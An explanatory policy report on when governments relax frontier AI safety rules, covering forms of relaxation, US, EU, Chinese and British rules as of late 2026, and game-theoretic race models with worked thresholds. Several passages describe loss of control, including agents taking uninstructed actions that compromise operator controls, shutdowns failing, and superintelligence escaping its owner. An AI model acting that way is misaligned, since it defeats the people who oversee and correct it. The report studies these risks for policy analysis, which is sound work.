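# What would lead a government to relax AI safety regulation and speed up frontier development

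## What counts as relaxing AI safety rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer for someone, so their developers cannot foresee every use. The few companies building them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. China, the European Union and several American states impose legal safety duties on developers, while the US federal government and Britain rely mostly on voluntary arrangements. Governments can also loosen these measures, and they often justify doing so by citing the fear that a foreign rival will get ahead.

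The rules deal mainly with two dangers. One is misuse, as when someone uses a model to design a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. European law covers both, requiring developers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). American agencies use the term "SI control incident" for a smaller failure, which guidance of October 2026 defines as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence",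 the term that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use in place of AI.) An operator may end such an incident in minutes by shutting the agent down, but if the shutdown fails, the incident becomes loss of control in the full sense.

Safety rules can delay the release of a finished model by requiring pre-release testing, in which a government, or someone acting for it, evaluates the model for dangerous capabilities. A bad result means more work and another round of tests. OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model in September 2026 after internal testing found that it fell short of safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The company made that decision itself, but a legal duty to pass the same tests would have caused the same delay. A few weeks can matter to a government that measures its lead in months. The lead is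 the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Racing means accepting more safety risk in order to develop a capability before a rival does.

### The forms a relaxation can take

A relaxation is a government act or deliberate omission that lowers the safety requirements on frontier AI developers or weakens enforcement of those requirements. Repeal is the clearest form. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

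A legislature can also relax rules by postponing them or narrowing their scope. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did both when it amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also took machinery out of the Act's direct application, although the European Commission can add health and safety requirements for machinery later, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. Neither change relaxed frontier rules. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) points out that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

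Waivers excuse particular companies from a rule that still binds everyone else. Texas, for example, has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which approved companies may test AI systems for a limited time with some state rules lifted. National-security exemptions depend on what a system is used for. The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. That exclusion was in the original 2024 Act, so it is part of the law's original scope rather than a relaxation. Widening it, or moving a civilian project under it, would be a relaxation.

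Non-enforcement is the hardest form of relaxation to prove because it leaves the text of the law unchanged. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight EU member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervising AI under the Act, though the deadline had passed the previous August. Slow administration would explain the delay just as well as reluctance would. The definition requires a deliberate omission, so an analyst would need further evidence, such as an instruction not to open cases or a budget that makes opening them impossible.

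Preemption means that national law overrides state or provincial law. Trump took a step towards it on 11 December 2025, when he directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A year of preemption efforts has produced an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The state laws still stand, so this counts as an attempted relaxation.

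Whether preemption relaxes regulation depends on what replaces the state rules. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If the federal requirements in those areas were weaker than the state requirements they displaced, the bill would relax regulation even though it created new federal law. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would displace only state laws less strict than the bill, so it would raise the minimum standard without relaxing any rules.

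The last form of relaxation is weakening the body that tests models. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates new models for the federal government. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (November 2026) reported that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre prominence and money. The end of publication is stronger evidence of weakening than the new reporting line, which could help or harm the centre, because outsiders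 can no longer check what the centre finds.

Some cases look like relaxations but fall outside the definition. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. No requirement was relaxed, because none existed yet. An analyst should record the letter as good evidence of what the administration wants. Illinois lawmakers moved the start of their frontier AI bill from 2027 to 2028 before they passed it, according to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). The delay weakened the bill, but Illinois still went from no rule to a rule. The same amendment would have been a relaxation if the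 legislature had made it after the governor signed the bill.

### Acceleration is a separate decision

Acceleration is state action that speeds frontier development, such as providing money, computing power or energy, or granting permits. Governments often announce it together with deregulation, and news reports tend to conflate the two, but a state can do either without the other. The table classifies individual acts because one government may perform several kinds within a year.

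| | Does not accelerate | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not relax** | The EU's AI Office sends model developers its first formal requests for information (August 2026) | Biden opens federal land to AI data centres while his safety order remains in force (January 2025) |
| **Relaxes** | Trump revokes Biden's safety order (January 2025) | The White House asks Congress to override state AI laws and to speed up permits for data centres (March 2026, a proposal only) |

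The proposal in the last cell is the legislative framework that the White House (2026) published on 20 March. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. A separate chapter asked for faster federal permits for data centres and their power supply. Congress could pass only the permit provisions, in which case a forecast of a faster build-out would be right but a forecast of "deregulation" would be wrong.

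### Company commitments are not government rules

AI companies can withdraw their own safety promises without anyone's approval, but this report does not count that as relaxing safety rules, because no government acts. For example, Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability unless it had adequate safeguards ready. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy and dropped its promise to stop even if competitors continued. Many people saw the change as a sign that safety standards were slipping across the industry.

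A company's change is harder to separate from a government's when a law uses the company's own policy as its standard. California's frontier AI law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer writes most of the framework. Illinois has chosen a similar design, with an annual review and 30 days to publish material changes, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). When a company weakens its framework, the state can therefore hold it to less, even though the statute hasn't changed. An analyst should log such a change under the company's name and watch how the state responds. If a regulator has the power to object and decides not to, that may be a deliberate omission.

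### What there was to relax in December 2026

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Its federal safety arrangements are voluntary. The main one comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

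The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*). A government can easily relax an unpublished framework without outsiders noticing, because they have no text to compare with later practice.

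On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves room for later laws, and the Associated Press noted that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The incident guidance of October 2026 is also voluntary. A federal relaxation would therefore mostly mean running fewer tests, shrinking the testing centre, or not following up on the accord.

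Binding American rules come from the states, and their dates differ.

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides the safety framework, it requires large developers to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who disclose dangers.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.
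- Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and a duty to file annual disclosure statements start on 1 January 2027. The rest starts on 1 January 2028, including safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and yearly audits by an outside firm.

Of these three laws, only California's bound developers in December 2026. The Illinois law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Because of that market share,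 developers may well treat the strictest of the three laws as a national standard. For the same reason, a law overriding them would be the biggest step the federal government could take to relax AI safety rules.

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Act included this one-year delay from the start, so the delay was not a relaxation. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 29 August it sent its first formal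 information requests, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Extending that deadline would relax frontier rules, unlike the postponement for high-risk systems.

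China regulates AI services at launch. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Much of this concerns political content and deception, and little addresses loss of control over AI systems. Filing still gives the state some control over when services launch, and officials could loosen it by approving services faster or requiring less of companies.

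Britain has no dedicated AI law to repeal, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. A British relaxation would therefore probably mean a smaller budget for the institute, a narrower remit or less access to models before release.

### The test for a claimed relaxation

Claims that a government is "about to loosen its AI rules" are usually too vague to check. They become checkable when they include a specific rule, a specific actor, a deadline, and the evidence that would settle the matter.

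For the Illinois audits, a usable claim is that by 31 December 2027 the Illinois legislature or Congress will repeal, postpone or override the yearly audit duty that SB 315 imposes from 1 January 2028. A signed amendment or an enacted federal statute would confirm this claim. A hostile speech, a draft bill or a White House letter might change the odds but would not confirm it. If the claim is that a court will void the duty after a Justice Department lawsuit, the actor is the department and the evidence is a final judgment.

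Omissions need more care because no signed decision records them. For the AI Office, the analyst could ask whether, by August 2027, the Commission announces that it will not fine model providers for some class of breach, or withdraws its information requests without a finding. For CAISI, publishing a new evaluation of a frontier model by a set date would be evidence against further weakening. The analyst has to choose these markers in advance, because almost any record of slow enforcement can later be interpreted as deliberate neglect.

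A trigger is an event without which a relaxation would not have happened when it did, and a counter-trigger is an event that pushes a government towards stricter rules. An indicator is an observable sign that changes the estimated probability of a relaxation. The White House letter to Utah was an indicator because it revealed an intention without changing any existing rule.

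## Calculating when a government gains by racing

A government that loosens safety rules to stay ahead of a rival accepts a higher chance of disaster in exchange for a higher chance of coming first. Whether the exchange makes sense depends on how much the looser rules speed up development, how bad it would be to come second, and how bad the disaster would be. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when a rational player would accept this exchange. Many of their models describe a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

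### Why a shrinking lead makes racing attractive

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

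A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Later authors call much the same quantity the winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to develop the decisive system first than second.

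If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium equals its lead divided by the winner's advantage, up to a maximum of 1. In a winner-takes-all race, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster. If the winner's advantage were half as large, the leader would choose 0.4. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the winner's advantage can take every precaution and still win.

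Knowing a rival's capability can make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams compete in a winner-takes-all race. If their capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, there is no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. Public knowledge raises the risk because even a strong team skimps on safety if its rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

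In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and applied the model to two states developing a dangerous military technology. "Decisiveness" is their term for how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. For example, at a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states keep their precautions. In simulations with strong enmity, public knowledge of capabilities made the race riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that level public knowledge was safer, because a state that could see it was well behind had little reason to risk cutting safety.

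The paper's main example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the project rose to 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and the first test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. On this reading, a government may start to race because it has become clear how to build the technology, even if no competitor's position has changed.

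A government can also be wrong about its position. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States kept building them and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the Sputnik launch, a public demonstration by a close rival, after which the United States revived its own delayed programme and launched a satellite within four months. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of gap and secrecy. The missile case also shows only that a government built faster, not that anyone lowered a safety requirement.

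### Whether mutual restraint can last

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too, and defects only out of fear that the other will. A promise of restraint is worthless in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone can enforce it, but it can hold without enforcement in a trust dilemma if each side can check on the other.

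In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive the condition that separates the two. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can substitute for people on most economic and military tasks. In their model, two equal countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, each loses c because of the danger.

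A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a trust dilemma, which the paper calls a coordination game, if c is larger. With A at 1, B at 0 and x at 0.2, the dividing line is c = 0.3. But if the rival has already accelerated, both countries lose c whether or not the second one accelerates, so the second always gains by accelerating too.

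In a extended version of the game, play runs over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each and ordinary returns from AI progress until then. If AGI looks distant, those ordinary returns matter most, and caution can last as long as it brings higher returns than racing. As AGI looks closer, its prize and its danger matter more. News of shorter timelines would push a country towards racing if it thinks the prize outweighs the danger, and towards restraint if it thinks the opposite.

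*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because racing could bring war, loss of control or the end of democratic government at home. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds one in nine, so even far from perfect inspection could give a state enough assurance to hold back. This threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If that value were 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to exceed one in two.

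They also show how a rational state could race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that developing superintelligence ends in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, it will develop superintelligence. If it put the chance of Chinese development below 10% and its other beliefs stayed the same, it would hold back.

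### The conditions under which pausing pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine these ideas in a model of two states that must each race or pause. They reach the prisoner's dilemma, the trust dilemma and two other situations from the same formulas. Four quantities decide the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the stronger state's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 at parity.
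- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck decides the race. It is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. In this model a catastrophe can be worse than total defeat, which Armstrong and colleagues' model did not allow. If W is 1, defeat is worth 0, so a C of 1.5 puts catastrophe one and a half times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

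A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and never causes a catastrophe. A state that races has a level of 0.85, so it causes one 15% of the time if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier survey reported a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Median forecasts of extinction are nearer 5%. None of these figures measures the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which the model uses, so the 15% is a judgement based on them.

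Racing also improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses, by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the racer's safety level of 0.85. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. It is 0.5 at parity and falls as the state's lead grows. The appendix then gives two thresholds for each state:

- If the rival pauses, pausing pays when C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.
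- If the rival races, pausing pays when C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

At parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first threshold is 1.59 and the second is 8.86. A state that puts C at 3 would therefore pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. The second threshold is much higher because a second racer adds little to the danger. If a state pauses while its rival races, it has an 18% chance of winning and still faces a 12% chance that the rival causes a catastrophe. If it races too, its chance of winning rises to 50% and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%.

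The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable, as in the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up. In Safe Harmony, both pause. For W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C:

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
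|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

A state gains 0.15 in speed by racing, so a follower that races can expect to overtake a leader that pauses if the gap is 0.1, but needs luck if the gap is 0.2. When its rival is already racing, a leader that puts C at 3 pauses with a lead of 0.2, because C is above its threshold of 1.35. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the threshold rises to 4.31, above C, and the leader races even though its values and its view of the danger haven't changed.

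A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7, the two thresholds at parity fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty has a similar effect, with thresholds of 0.76 and 2.16 when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Their formulas don't quite support that reading, because one of the two states always wins, and even when both "pause", one eventually builds superintelligence safely. A pause in the model is therefore closer to keeping strict safety rules than to a permanent ban.

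They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, which would favour restraint. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and Biden's safety order, which Trump has since revoked. The revocation shows that a government can remove a rule while public worry persists, but it doesn't prove that Washington's estimate of C fell.

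### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, makes the effect of a shock easier to follow. It assumes that the rival's choice is fixed and adds no risk. Racing raises the state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, but adds a 15% risk of catastrophe whoever wins. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the risk arises only if the racer wins.

When W is 1, a safe loss is worth nothing and holding back is worth 0.5. Racing is worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15C, or 0.68 − 0.15C. The two options are equal when C is 1.2, so the state races if it puts C below 1.2. If it puts C at 1.5, for example, it keeps its rules.

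Suppose a shock, such as an unexpectedly strong foreign model, cuts the chance of winning to 0.3 without racing and 0.7 with it. Holding back is now worth 0.3 and racing is worth 0.595 − 0.15C. The threshold for C rises to about 1.97, so the state that puts C at 1.5 switches to racing.

The same shock has no such effect if the prize is smaller. With W at 0.7, a safe loss is worth 0.3, so the state loses less by coming second. The shock raises the threshold from about 0.54 to about 1.08, so a state that puts C at 1.5 keeps its rules in both cases.

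When W is 1, the shock changes the choice only of states that put C between 1.2 and 1.97. A state that puts C at 1.0 was already racing, and one that puts it at 3.0 still does not race. The same event can therefore lead one government to race and have no effect on another, which an analyst who looks only at the size of the shock will miss.

### What a trigger has to change

An event can lead a government to relax regulation by changing the perceived lead, the prize, the perceived risk or beliefs about the rival. The next table changes one part of the worked example at a time. W is 1 and the added risk is 15% unless the first column lists a different value.

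| Change to the example | Chance of winning if the state holds back | Chance of winning if it races | Racing pays if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 1.20 |
| State falls behind and racing helps more | 30% | 70% | 1.97 |
| State falls behind and racing helps as much as before | 30% | 60% | 1.40 |
| State falls far behind | 5% | 15% | 0.52 |
| Winner's advantage is 0.7 | 50% | 80% | 0.54 |
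| Added risk is 10% | 50% | 80% | 2.20 |
| Added risk is 30% | 50% | 80% | 0.20 |

Falling behind gives a state more reason to race mainly when racing would help it catch up. If racing still adds only 30 percentage points, the threshold rises from 1.20 to just 1.40, and the state that puts C at 1.5 does not switch. A state that falls too far behind to catch up has less reason to race than it had at parity. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, similarly finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. A government is therefore more likely to relax safety rules on news that a rival has narrowed the gap than on news that the rival has won.

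The prize grows when a government comes to believe the winner could do more with AI, for example after a demonstration that AI can disable an opponent's air defences. Agreements to share the gains would shrink it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by AI companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. In their model, the pledge leaves the companies less to compete for, so they choose higher safety levels. A comparable pledge between states would work the same way, but it would be hard to enforce.

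A lower estimate of the risk can increase a government's incentive to race more than losing its lead does. If the estimated added risk falls from 15% to 10%, the threshold rises to 2.20, which is higher than after the foreign shock. A convincing advance in controlling AI systems could therefore lead a government to relax its rules even if no rival had done anything. An accident that doubled the estimate from 15% to 30% would strongly discourage racing, because the government would then race only if it thought catastrophe was barely worse than defeat.

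Beliefs about the rival have the largest effect in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. The threshold at parity rises from 1.59 to 8.86 if the rival decides to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to skimp on safety.

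Such beliefs are hard to check, because companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which capabilities become visible only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which racing continues forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. An intelligence report about a secret programme could therefore prompt a government to race even if the report were false.

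### Where the models are weak

All these models treat a state or company as a single decision-maker with stable preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American governing party also has to win elections every few years, which may lead it to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and an interest in competitive policies. A government might relax its rules to please donors while citing a foreign threat, in which case its private estimates of W and C would not explain the decision.

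Assuming only two players probably understates the danger. In the example with capabilities between 0 and 2, two teams that know nothing about capabilities create no risk, but five create a 60% risk. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Several American and Chinese companies are competing at the frontier, so a government that restrains one of them has to consider that company's domestic competitors as well as its foreign ones.

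The payoffs are a more serious problem for forecasting. Nobody can observe a government's C, and if an analyst infers it from the government's decisions, the model only reproduces those decisions. The result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. Before the shock in the worked example, a state that puts C at 1.5 holds back if the assumed risk is 15% but races if it is 10%. The calculation is more reliable for showing which way a given piece of news should push a government, and that the push will matter only if the government was already close to changing its mind.

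Most real decisions are also much less stark than a choice between racing and pausing. Postponing an audit might add one percentage point of risk and raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. With W at 1, the government would gain by postponing if C were below 1.48, a higher threshold than for the full race. If postponing raised the chance of winning only to 51%, C would have to be below 0.49. A small relaxation can therefore be harder to justify than a large one if it saves little time.

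The risk can also change during a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that faster development leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when they reach the next. A race that lasts for years could therefore add more risk than a government estimated when it entered. Cumulative danger might also restrain the players, since Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that including this danger in a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

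### Is winning decisive?

The case for racing is strongest when W is close to 1, meaning the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. According to Katzke and Futerman, military capability would have to leap forward very quickly for this to happen, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate can't be dominated.

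Some analysts think AI could do this by finding an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is doubtful. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary, he argues that countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. If these sceptics are right, W is well below 1 and many shocks that look alarming should not change a government's choice. But the calculation depends on what leaders believe, so a government wrongly convinced of a decisive advantage will still act on that belief.

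Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption for the sake of argument but draw the opposite conclusion. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and they expect control to be hardest when progress is very rapid. A rival that saw such a system coming might also attack the data centres before it was finished, a risk that Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out. News that raises W may therefore raise C too.

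In the worked example, a state that puts W at 0.7 and C at 0.8 holds back because C is above the threshold of 0.54. If a breakthrough raises its estimate of W to 1, the threshold rises to 1.2 and the state races. But if the breakthrough also raises its estimate of C to 1.5, it still holds back. A forecaster therefore has to ask what officials learned from the breakthrough about danger as well as power.

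It is also uncertain whether the two leading countries are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to get there first. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is hard to reconcile with a determined effort to win. But they warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American claim that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

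## Checking how much speed relaxation would buy

The threshold calculation assumes that looser rules make a country's developers faster. If a rule doesn't slow them down, the government has no strategic reason to remove it. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how long each rule delays them and compare that delay with the country's lead.

In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, estimated that the US led China in AI by about eight months. CAISI (2026) compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked only two months behind.

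Eight months is a reasonable but uncertain yardstick, since other estimates fall on both sides of it. Time gives an average of seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), found that leading open models trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

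### Alexander's estimate

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers equivalent to a lead of one to two years. He then adds up the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, including the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities.

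He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do such testing, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He guesses that training GPT-6 will cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about a tenth of a percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the true cost to about 1%. He expects the next demands to be outside audits and chips that reveal their location, which might add another 1%. A country that could have trained a model 10 times larger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times larger.

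These figures also imply a delay. Suppose every doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to the lead. If the computing advantage is R, the lead is L and the rules raise training costs by a fraction c, the rules cause a delay of L × ln(1 + c) / ln(R). With R at 10, L at one to two years and c at 2%, the delay is three to six days.

### Testing the assumptions

The tenfold advantage may be an overestimate. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the United States 75% of the world's frontier computing power and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's position therefore depends heavily on how many American chips it can buy or smuggle.

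Alexander's lead of one to two years is also longer than the measured lead. But with R at 5 and L at eight months, a 2% cost still amounts to about three days of lead, so the conclusion holds even with large errors in R and L.

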